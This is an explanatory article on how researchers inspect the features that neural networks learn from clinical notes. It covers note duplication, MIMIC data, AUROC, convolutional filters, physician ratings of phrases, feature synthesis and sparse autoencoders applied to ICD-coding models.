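# Checking what neural networks learn from clinical notes, and whether it matches medical knowledge

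## Clinical notes and the features a network learns from them

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes about a patient. Researchers train neural networks on these notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, return within a month of going home, or receive a given diagnosis. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its predictions fit past records, without anyone specifying which phrases matter. In the process, some parts of the network, called features, come to respond to particular kinds of text. One feature may respond to mentions of metastatic cancer and another to a heading that a single department puts at the top of every note, and both may improve predictions on past records. Researchers inspect features to find out whether a model depends on medical information or on incidental text such as the heading.

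### What a note contains

Clinicians continued to write prose notes after hospitals introduced structured forms. According to *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), they use notes to communicate with each other, inform patients and record plans. A note can include a clinician's interpretation of a potassium level, while a laboratory table holds only the value. *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes* (Craig, Arias and Gillman, 2017) lists other contents, including the patient's history and ongoing conditions, the treatments tried and whether they worked, instructions for home and, occasionally, a direct opinion on the prognosis. Some of this information appears only in the notes. For example, if nobody treated a patient's dementia during a stay, the billing data may omit it even though the doctor's note mentions it.

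Clinicians write a "history and physical" at the start of a hospital stay, progress notes each day, and a discharge summary at the end, while consultants and surgeons add their own notes. *Using natural language processing to identify acute care patients* drew on 418,393 intensive care notes, after excluding radiology and a few other categories. Nurses wrote 70% of them and physicians wrote 23%. A prediction made at admission cannot draw on a summary written a week later. Some discharge notes are not even available at discharge. At the Florida hospital that Craig and colleagues studied, clinicians wrote 40% of them after the patient had left.

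Much of the text in clinical notes also repeats earlier text in the same patient's record. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system. They counted a word as duplicate if it fell inside any run of ten words already present in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The method misses paraphrase, and it cannot distinguish copied text from text that two authors wrote using the same template.

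Record software can separate copied, templated and typed text because it logs where each character came from. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, used that log for 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. In notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. In notes by senior attending physicians, the shares were 17%, 57% and 26%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes by residents with orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note included "No new imaging", copied from a note two days old, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. The error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one reviewer and one unit, and most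 of the errors were omissions. Still, a phrase in a note is weak evidence that anyone observed what it describes that day.

In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) removed templates and repeated passages from a sample of Stanford charts, which cut the text by 47.3%. On their outcome prediction tasks, F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine missed cases and false alarms, changed by no more than 0.018 in either direction. The removed text therefore added little useful information for these predictions. Even so, a model trained on complete notes may well have a feature that responds to a template.

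### MIMIC and ICD codes

Privacy law keeps most notes inside the hospitals that produced them. The main exception is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of de-identified databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can download it once they have taken a course on protecting human subjects and signed a data use agreement. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a release covering 38,597 adults who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012; 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of its successor that spans 2008 to 2019. The free text for MIMIC-IV, called *MIMIC-IV-Note*, consists of 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology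 reports. It has no nursing or daily progress notes, so anyone who wants those from MIMIC has to use MIMIC-III.

De-identification also changes the notes. In MIMIC-IV, software replaced each name, place or other identifier with three underscores, and the curators deleted the social history and discharge instructions from every summary. A network trained on these notes therefore gets underscores where a working hospital's notes would have identifiers, and gets no text from the section where a doctor would describe the patient's circumstances.

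MIMIC also supplies many of the labels that models learn to predict, including ICD codes. The International Classification of Diseases gives every diagnosis a code. In its ninth revision, for example, 038.9 stands for unspecified septicaemia. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists payment, planning, mortality statistics and research among its uses. At the Boston hospital, trained coders read the signed notes and then assign codes for up to 39 diagnoses per stay. The codes are only roughly in order of importance because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the billing department has little incentive to rank them well. A network that predicts ICD codes from a discharge summary is therefore reproducing a coder's reading of that summary. This is useful, but it differs from diagnosing a patient, and a feature can predict the codes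 very well by responding to the wording that coders look for.

### What models predict, and how well

Researchers often use clinical notes to predict readmission, death, length of stay and ICD codes. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) uses all four tasks on MIMIC-III. In *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes*, Yang (2026) predicts survival at 15, 30, 60 and 365 days after discharge. The broadest demonstration outside MIMIC is NYUTron, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues built from 7.25 million notes at the NYU Langone hospitals in New York and then adapted to five tasks (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023).

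| Prediction by NYUTron | Note used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Discharge note | 0.799 |
| Death during the stay | History and physical | 0.949 |
| Burden of chronic disease, in bands | History and physical | 0.894 |
| Length of stay, in four bands | History and physical | 0.787 |
| Insurer's initial refusal to pay | History and physical | 0.872 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual yardstick; many papers write AUC or c-statistic. Take one patient at random who had the outcome and one who did not. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores that the model gives them, then

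AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻).

Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A value of 0.799 means that the model puts the readmitted patient higher in about 80 of 100 such pairs. (For tasks with several bands, the measure compares each band with the rest.)

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. When Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron live in early 2022, it reached an AUROC of 0.787 on readmission and flagged 82.3% of the patients who were readmitted, but roughly four in five of the patients it flagged were not. AUROC also depends on which notes are used for testing. In one comparison on readmission, it was 0.841 on notes drawn at random from the training period and 0.802 on notes from the months after it. AUROC also doesn't show which patterns in the text produced the score, and finding them requires examining the model's internals.

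### From words to numbers

Software first cuts a note into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. Different types of network then process the embeddings differently.

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, set out the arithmetic. Write **w**ᵢ for the embedding of the *i*-th word. A filter three words wide consists of three lists of weights, **f**₁, **f**₂ and **f**₃, and its score at position *i* is

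*F*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ·**f**₁ + **w**ᵢ₊₁·**f**₂ + **w**ᵢ₊₂·**f**₃,

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a model they trained on product reviews, one filter gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, of which "still" contributed 1.58, "working" 1.22 and "perfect" 3.62. The filter moves one word at a time, so a note of 700 words yields 698 scores. Max pooling keeps the highest and discards the rest (a negative maximum becomes zero). Each filter thus hands on a single number for the whole note, which can be traced back to one three-word phrase, and the network loses both the position of the phrase and how often it occurred. A final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. The 2017 readmission model of Craig and colleagues has this design.

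NYUTron is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates with information from the other tokens. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state. In "family meeting held", the word "held" means that something took place, while in "heparin held" it means that staff withheld a drug. The word's embedding is the same in both phrases, but its hidden states differ because the layers have added information from the neighbouring words.

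*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used a model related to NYUTron that accepts at most 512 tokens and has 768 numbers per token in its hidden states. In the unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the median resident's note was 10,690 characters long, several times too long for this model. Unless the developers split such a note into pieces, the model never receives most of it.

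### Features and attributions

A feature is any quantity inside the network whose value rises for some inputs and not for others. In a convolutional network, the natural candidate is a filter. In a transformer, it may be a neuron (one position in a layer's list of numbers) or a direction (a weighted sum over many positions). A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to search for useful directions automatically. A feature's value on a particular piece of text is its activation, and a feature "fires" on a phrase when its activation there is high.

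An attribution is a score for how much a word or feature contributed to one prediction. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about image networks, distinguishes studying what part of a network responds to in general from studying which part of one example produced the response. Jacovi and colleagues draw a similar line for text, between explaining a trained model and explaining a single prediction. Suppose a filter in the simple convolutional network has a weight of 0.8 in the final layer. On Mr A's note its activation is 3, so it adds 2.4 to the sum behind his predicted risk. On Mrs B's note its activation is 0, so it adds nothing. The filter and its weight are part of the model and are the same for both patients, while the 2.4 is specific to Mr A's prediction. Deeper networks have no such exact product, so attribution methods have to approximate a feature's contribution.

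Confusing attributions with features leads to poor audits. A display that highlights "metastatic" in Mr A's note is an attribution, and it does not show whether the feature behind it also activates on "no metastatic disease" in another patient's note.

### Four questions about one feature

A reviewer who wants to know whether a feature is medically sound needs to establish what the feature responds to, whether the model uses it, whether it agrees with medical knowledge, and whether it would hold at another hospital or in another year. The answers can diverge widely. For example, suppose a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive care notes has a feature that fires on "family meeting held".

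A reviewer needs only the texts and a feature's activations to find out what the feature responds to. For one feature, the passages with the highest activations include "family meeting held", "met with family at bedside" and, somewhat lower, "team meeting held". This feature tracks recorded meetings, mainly with relatives. So far, no evidence connects it to the prediction of death.

The list of passages would look the same whether or not the model uses the feature. To test whether it does, the reviewer sets the feature's activation to zero, runs the same notes again and compares the outputs. If the average predicted risk for notes with the phrase drops from, say, 40% to 25%, the model was using the feature. If the outputs don't change, the later layers may give the feature almost no weight, or another feature that fires on "comfort measures only" may carry the same information.

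If the risk did drop, whether the feature agrees with medical knowledge depends partly on whether the reviewer requires a cause of death or accepts a marker of severe illness. A family meeting does not cause death, but intensive care staff often call one when a patient is doing badly, and a physician would readily recognise the association. The answer also depends on whether the decision to withdraw life support had already been made. If relatives and doctors agreed to this at the meeting, the note records a decision that was expected to lead to death, and the model is "predicting" an outcome that staff already expected. The phrase alone does not show whether this happened.

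If the model is moved to a hospital that meets every family within three days of admission, the phrase will appear in the notes of both survivors and dying patients. The feature will still fire on the same words, so it will raise the predicted risk for everyone. If the new hospital's template uses "family conference completed" instead, the feature won't fire. In both cases, the feature was a shortcut, a signal tied to the habits of the place where the model learned it.

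Real models lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital. Jiang and colleagues compared a Manhattan hospital with a Brooklyn one, and at each, a model fine-tuned on the hospital's own notes beat one fine-tuned on the other's. Rahman and colleagues found that tuning on local notes raised AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74% across four hospitals and helped most where data were scarce. They link the uneven performance to sample size, patients' age, the number of other illnesses and the length of notes. Both studies measured whole models, so finding out whether the family-meeting feature contributes to the loss would require measuring, on the new hospital's notes, how often the feature fires and how many of the patients whose notes trigger it die.

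## Reading the phrases that activate a feature

To find out what a feature responds to, a reviewer can run many notes through the network, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and look for what they have in common. The procedure is easy to follow in the readmission model that Craig and colleagues published in 2017, because its network is shallow enough for a reviewer to trace each internal value to three words in a note. Transformers have largely replaced such networks, but reviewers still name features in much the same way.

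### A readmission model with traceable phrases

Craig and colleagues obtained doctors' discharge notes for 141,226 stays at Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida between 2004 and 2014. They trained a network on 113,077 of them to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days, used 12,566 for validation and tested it on the other 15,583. They left out patients who went to a hospice or died within 30 days of discharge. Patients who returned to a different hospital count as not readmitted, so some labels are wrong.

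Before training, the team removed names, numbers, dates and punctuation, and used the headings in each note to put its sections into a standard order. They cut long notes after 700 words and filled up short ones with the word PADDING. This limits what a reviewer can find later. For example, no feature can respond to a drug dose, because the numbers are gone. A filter that fires on a run of PADDING would in effect detect short notes.

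The network reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the test notes. The team also fitted a logistic regression to the components of LACE, a standard readmission score: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (other illnesses) and earlier emergency visits. This regression reached 0.66, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.67 using only word frequencies from the notes. Adding the LACE data to the network's input left its AUROC at 0.70. The network's gain over LACE is therefore real but small, and the model is interesting mainly because a reader can examine how its parts work.

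Write *z*ₖ for the score that filter *k* passes on after max pooling, *w*ₖ for its weight in the final layer and *b* for a constant. The predicted probability of readmission is

*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Craig and colleagues call the product *c*ₖ = *w*ₖ*z*ₖ the contribution of node *k*. Since *z*ₖ is the score of one phrase, a reviewer can find the largest contributions to a prediction and look up the three words that produced each one.

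This example uses invented numbers for three nodes and three notes, with *b* = −1.4. Each cell has the winning phrase, its pooled score and the resulting contribution.

| | Node 1, weight 0.9 | Node 2, weight −0.5 | Node 3, weight 0.4 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | "prognosis remains poor", 2.0, +1.8 | "final discharge diagnosis", 3.0, −1.5 | "prednisone taper daily", 1.5, +0.6 | 38% |
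| Note B | "condition still guarded", 1.0, +0.9 | "final discharge diagnosis", 3.0, −1.5 | nothing above zero, 0 | 12% |
| Note C | nothing above zero, 0 | "final discharge diagnosis", 3.0, −1.5 | "steroid cream daily", 0.5, +0.2 | 6% |
| Largest absolute contribution | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 | 0 | 0.25 | |

For Note A the sum is −1.4 + 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38.

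A real network has too many nodes to read them all, so the team recorded every node's contributions across the training notes and sampled from the nodes with the largest absolute values and those with the largest standard deviations. The example shows why it helps to use both measures. Node 2 has a large contribution, but it fires on a heading that every note contains and lowers every patient's risk by the same amount. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, and it doesn't help tell patients apart. Ranking by absolute value would catch a node that adds 2.0 on one note in 10,000 and nothing on the rest, which matters a great deal for that one patient but has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

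Craig and colleagues then read the words behind each chosen node's most extreme contributions and named the node. Because a node's weight is the same for every note, they were in effect reading the phrases with the most extreme pooled scores. The weight only determines whether those phrases raise or lower the predicted risk.

They published four named features: a clinician's opinion that the prognosis is poor, a biopsy or heart surgery, steroids in the patient's chart, and ongoing diabetes. As they point out, the procedures would also appear in orders and billing data. They also suggested that hospitals could study such features for administrative purposes.

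All four names sound medically reasonable, but the evidence for them is weak. The team called the exercise a "cursory study". They did not report how many nodes they read or how many they could not name, so readers cannot tell whether the four are typical. They also knew which model and node each phrase came from when they chose the names, and they used no independent raters.

They also did not test the names. If a node detects ongoing diabetes, it should fire on "insulin dependent diabetic" and stay near zero on "mother had diabetes". A second reader who knows only the name could predict which of fifty unseen phrases activate the node, and the reader's accuracy would show how good the name is. This test matters most for the node named "a biopsy or heart surgery", because the two procedures have little in common. The node may respond to invasive procedures in general, or to two separate kinds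 of phrase. There is better evidence that the network used these nodes than that their names are right, because the arithmetic of the contributions is exact.

### Filters in a diagnosis model

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis from Admission Notes* (Li, Konomis and colleagues, 2017) lists phrases that activate a network's filters. The network chose one of ten main diagnoses, such as pneumonia, stroke or gastrointestinal bleeding, from the admission information in 13,152 MIMIC-III records. Its weighted F1 score was 0.80, against 0.68 for the best of four simpler methods. It had 192 filters, 64 each for phrases of three, four and five words. The team picked two filters of each width at random and listed the ten phrases in the test notes that activated each one most. Picking at random is fairer than picking the most striking filters, though six out of 192 is a small sample.

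Both filters for three-word phrases were narrow. All ten phrases for one began with "aortic stenosis", a narrowing of a heart valve, and all ten for the other began with "hyperlipidemia", or high blood fats. Aortic stenosis is also one of the ten diagnoses that the network had to choose from. In many of these records, the patient had presumably been diagnosed before admission, so the filter only had to match the name of the disease.

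The longer phrases reveal more. One filter fired on "to have substernal chest pain" and "and developed sharp chest pain", but its top ten phrases also included "was stable without chest pain" and "her bms no chest pain". Another filter responded to descriptions of stool. Its top phrases included "and passed dark black stool", which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, and "dark brown well formed stool", which is normal. A filter for respiratory failure had "mother respiratory failure hepatitis" among its top phrases. The input included each patient's family history, so the illness may well have been the mother's.

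The lists from Li and colleagues support the claim that each filter responds to a topic. This is weaker than their conclusion that the filters extract critical patterns for diagnosis and that the network learns to imitate a clinician's procedure. A clinician would treat "no chest pain" and "sharp chest pain" as opposite findings, but these filters gave both a high score. The network could still have told them apart using other filters, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They also ranked phrases by activation, without the output weights that Craig and colleagues used, so a reader cannot tell which diagnosis the chest-pain filter made more likely.

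### Asking physicians to judge the phrases

Neither team asked an outside clinician to judge the phrases. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues did so in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), for networks that predict ICD codes from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. A physician saw 100 predicted codes, each with snippets from four methods, and marked the snippets that adequately explained the code, without knowing which method had produced each snippet.

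One method traced predictions back through a max-pooling network much like the readmission model. For each four-word phrase, it added up the output weights of the filters whose highest score fell on that phrase, then chose the phrase with the largest total. Another network replaced max pooling with attention, which learns for each code how much weight to give each position in the text. The remaining methods were a logistic regression on single words and a simple search for phrases that resemble the code's official description.

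| Source of the snippet | Informative, of 100 | Highly informative, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Network with attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network with max pooling | 36 | 13 |

The max-pooling network came last, with a useful snippet for about a third of its codes. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which ignores how strongly each filter fired. The result also depends on what the physician counted as an explanation. For a heart failure code, this network's snippet mentioned hydralazine and Imdur, which doctors prescribe for heart failure, but the physician rejected it.

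Such ratings call for some caution, because a physician can find a snippet informative even if it has nothing to do with how a network reached its prediction. The snippets in the top row of the table came from a search for the code's description, which uses no prediction model, yet the physician found them as informative as those from the attention network. The comparison slightly favours the search, because Mullenbach and colleagues excluded cases where no phrase matched.

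*Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) used a convolutional network to decide from 1,610 discharge summaries whether patients had any of ten conditions, including advanced heart disease and alcohol abuse. For each condition, clinicians rated the five phrases that most influenced the model, from 0 for unrelated to 3 for a direct indicator. The network's phrases averaged 2.44, while medical terms from a conventional system, which looks up concepts in a dictionary, averaged 1.9. The raters did not know where the phrases came from, but they were not fully independent, because they had labelled the same notes earlier and knew the definitions of the conditions.

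A reviewer looking for documentation artefacts should also read the phrases one by one, even when the average rating is good, because an average can hide the most interesting ones. The published phrases for alcohol abuse include "EtOH abuse" and "heavy alcohol abuse", but also "Drug Reactions Attending", which looks like the end of one template heading and the start of the next. Another phrase on the list, "Consciousness Alert", looks like part of a standard examination form.

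### Sentences in memory-clinic letters

Many networks have no filters that can be traced directly to a phrase. Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018), in *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, compressed all of a patient's notes into one list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular phrase, so they found influential words by calculating how much a small change in each word's input value would change the prediction. For a similar problem, Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Representations of Memory Impairment in a Clinical Notes Classification Model*, deleted one sentence at a time.

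The study used 106 letters from a memory clinic: 32 about patients with dementia, 30 about patients with mild cognitive impairment and 44 about patients with no impairment. The researchers first removed sentences that gave away the diagnosis, such as a recommendation to start rivastigmine, a drug for dementia. A pretrained model turned each remaining sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processed these lists in order, updating an internal state at each step. It classified 69% of the letters correctly, whereas always choosing the largest group would give 41.5%.

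To measure the importance of a sentence, Ormerod and colleagues divided the network's output for the correct diagnosis without the sentence by its output with it:

*r* = output(letter without the sentence) / output(whole letter).

If *r* is below 1, the sentence supported the correct diagnosis. If *r* is above 1, the sentence misled the network.

The results for unimpaired patients would surprise a doctor. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a memory and thinking test scored out of 30, so 29 is close to perfect. Yet the sentence reporting a score of 29 had a ratio of 8.1, making it one of the most misleading for a diagnosis of no impairment. A score of 22 had a ratio of 12.9 and a score of 19 had a ratio of 2.1, so the ratios do not follow the scores. The sentence that most supported "no impairment" reported agitation, disinhibition and irritability, all of which can occur in dementia.

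Ormerod and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The letters mention the MMSE 84 times, equally often for each diagnosis. A third of the mentions therefore concern unimpaired patients, who make up 42% of the letters, so the network can gain a little accuracy by treating any mention of the test as evidence against "no impairment". Sentences about mood and anxiety were more common in the unimpaired group, so they count as evidence for "no impairment". The network seems to have learned which topics go with which diagnosis, while the score, which a doctor would read first, had little effect. A reviewer who saw only that MMSE sentences were influential would probably have approved of what the network had learned.

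The exact ratios are less reliable. If deleting a sentence raises the output from 0.2 to 1.6, the ratio is 8, but the same increase from 2.0 to 3.4 in another letter gives a ratio of 1.7. If the output for the whole letter is negative, the meaning of the ratio reverses. For example, if deleting a sentence lowers the output from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2, although the sentence had been raising the output. Subtracting one output from the other would avoid both problems.

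The team also looked for something closer to features by grouping sentences with similar embeddings. Of 30 groups, 15 correlated significantly with importance for at least one diagnosis, but only weakly, at around 0.2 or less. One group included mentions of patients' children and of patients who had come to the clinic unaccompanied. The team describes this group as favouring "no impairment", which is plausible, since people with dementia often need someone to bring them. But the MMSE group also correlates positively with "no impairment", and the team describes it as counting against that diagnosis, so the direction of these links is uncertain. No group correlated with dementia, and the network recognised only 29% of the dementia letters. The study used few letters, written by a small number of clinicians, so it is best read as a demonstration of how sentence review can expose a bad rule.

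### Writing an input instead of searching for one

Li and colleagues called their phrase lists a visualisation of the filters. In research on image networks, the term has a stricter meaning. *Feature Visualization* uses it for generating an input that shows what a part of the network responds to. The researcher starts with random noise and calculates how the feature's activation *a* would change with a small change in each part of the input *x*. A small step in the direction that raises the activation gives a new input,

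*x* ← *x* + η∇*a*(*x*),

where ∇*a*(*x*) is the list of those rates of change and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the noise may turn into stripes, fur or some other pattern that strongly activates the feature.

A search can only return phrases that somebody has written. If every note in a collection with the words "poor prognosis" also mentions hospice, the top-activating examples will contain both, and a reviewer cannot tell which of them is needed to activate the feature. A synthesised input could contain just one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives this ability to separate correlated properties as one reason for synthesising inputs for language models.

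A researcher cannot change a word like "pain" slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. They can adjust the embeddings instead, but the best embedding may not match any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a small model of image captions in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. The cosine similarity between the optimised embeddings and the nearest real words averaged 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

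They did better by giving every position in the phrase a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusting the probabilities:

**p** = softmax((log **q** + **g**) / τ).

Here **q** holds the current probabilities, **g** is random noise, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1. As the temperature τ falls, nearly all the probability goes to one word, so the procedure ends with real words. The resulting five-word inputs activated their neurons more strongly than the best phrases from a search of captions. For a neuron tied to the word "race", the search returned "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the synthesised input "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32. The synthesised input also showed that the neuron responds to motorbike racing, which the search had missed. But its words don't form a coherent phrase,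 so a reader still has to guess what it means.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the result consist of real words. They sampled 924 neurons from BERT, an early transformer language model, taking 77 from each of 12 layers. For each neuron, they placed one random input between two fixed markers, ran it through the model and adjusted it by gradient ascent for 5,000 steps. They also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary to find the one that activated the neuron most.

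The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words produced only 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised inputs also did not resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, below the similarity in BERT between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far below that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

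Groups of neurons gave clearer results. The team took 100 words, found the neurons that each word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one input for the whole group. The word nearest to the optimised input was never the original word with ten neurons per group, but it was in 67% of cases with 250. The team acknowledges that this is partly circular, because they chose the neurons by their response to the original word, but it does show that the method can recover a word when enough neurons respond to it.

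Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that a neuron's most activating word does not faithfully explain what it encodes. The similarity results support the first conclusion. The 3% figure is harder to interpret because, as they note, the optimised inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit regions of the input space that contain no text. Hospital notes consist of words, so a clinical model never receives such inputs, and a neuron's behaviour on real notes matters more for an audit. They also tested words one at a time, but clinical meaning often depends on a neighbouring word such as "no".

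### What replaced these methods

Recent work mostly studies the features of sparse autoencoders instead of filters and single neurons. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes these features as a more precise target than neurons. Synthesis has also improved. Cardoso and colleagues build a short prompt from words to which the model assigns high probability, then swap words one at a time and keep the swaps that raise the feature's activation. Their prompts beat those of an earlier word-swapping method for 70% of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Three raters, one of them an author, also judged the prompts easier to interpret on a set of 60 features. None of this work used clinical notes.

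According to Cardoso and colleagues, searching existing text is still the standard approach because one pass through a large collection finds passages for thousands of features at once. Reviewers of sparse autoencoders therefore work much as Craig and colleagues did in 2017, but with longer passages and a different kind of feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a refinement that deletes words from each passage as long as at least half of the activation remains. This makes it easier to see what the passages have in common, but it can remove too much from clinical notes. If a feature ignores negation, "her bms no chest pain" shrinks to "chest pain", and the reviewer no longer sees that the feature also fires for patients without chest pain.

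## Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

In a transformer, the phrases that activate a single neuron most strongly often cover several topics, whereas those for a filter in a convolutional network usually share one. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split these mixtures into features with one topic each. An SAE is a second network, trained on the hidden states of the first, that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list.

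### Why a neuron can respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to models of clinical data, describes the same problem in those models, where a single position in a model's list of numbers typically mixes unrelated clinical concepts.

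The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction that runs across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model needs features for wound infection, diabetes and a template heading. It can spread the three directions evenly:

wound infection (1, 0), diabetes (−0.5, 0.87), heading (−0.5, −0.87).

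The first number is −0.5 for both diabetes and the heading, so a reviewer who collects the passages with the lowest first number will get a mixture of the two, even though the second number separates them. The arrangement works only when few features are active at once. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the state is (0, 0), the same as for a passage with none of them.

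### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large collection of hidden states. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, use the standard form. Write **x** for the hidden state of one token. The encoder computes the activations of *m* features,

**f** = ReLU(**E**(**x** − **b**) + **c**),

where **E** is a table of learned weights, **b** and **c** are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from these activations:

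**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**h**₁ + *f*₂**h**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**h**ₘ.

Each **h**ᵢ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over many tokens,

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, so the SAE learns to represent each token with few of them. A larger λ leads to fewer active features per token and worse reconstructions.

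In the example with two numbers, a passage that mentions diabetes at strength 2 has the state (−1, 1.74). A well-trained encoder turns this into activations of 0 for wound infection, about 2 for diabetes and 0 for the heading. The penalty makes the diabetes activation slightly too low. If that activation is *a*, the loss is (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 1.9. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) calls this underestimate shrinkage.

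The TopK variant has no penalty, so it avoids that source of shrinkage. It keeps the *K* largest activations, sets the others to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) kept 16 of 3,072 features per token. The drawback is that a TopK SAE allows the same number of features for a comma as for a complicated diagnosis.

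The developers also have to choose how many features the list contains. With a long list, a single diabetes feature may split into separate ones for insulin, foot ulcers and diet, which researchers call feature splitting. *Glyph* uses a remedy named after Matryoshka dolls, which rebuilds the hidden state several times, using only the first *m* features each time, for several values of *m*, and averages the errors. Because some of these reconstructions use only the earliest features, those features tend to become broad. O'Neill and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, an infection feature might not activate on "wound infection" because a wound feature already covers it. A reviewer who relied on the infection feature would then undercount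 infections.

### A wound infection behind the word "and"

Wu and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a transformer with 110 million parameters that assigns ICD codes to MIMIC-III notes. They used 38,427 notes for training and 8,750 for evaluation. The usual way to explain such a model is to highlight the tokens that label attention scores highest for each code. Label attention developed from the attention network that Mullenbach and colleagues tested with a physician.

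Label attention can highlight words that seem irrelevant. For code 998.59, postoperative wound infection, it highlighted the word "and". Wu and colleagues ran the hidden state of "and" through a sparse autoencoder and found an active feature that they named "failure of wound healing". A word's hidden state draws on neighbouring words, so the hidden state of "and" can contain information about an infected wound mentioned in the same sentence. The word's high score may therefore have reflected medically relevant information.

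To link features to codes, the team ablated them one at a time. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the hidden state and recorded the change in each code's predicted probability:

**x̃** = **x** − *f*ᵢ**h**ᵢ, δ = *p*(**x**) − *p*(**x̃**).

The codes with the largest drops are the ones that depend most on the feature. Subtracting the feature leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged, including anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the whole state with an edited reconstruction adds the SAE's errors to the effect of the ablation. When Sainsbury and colleagues switched from replacement to subtraction, the noise in their experiments fell by a factor of about 86.

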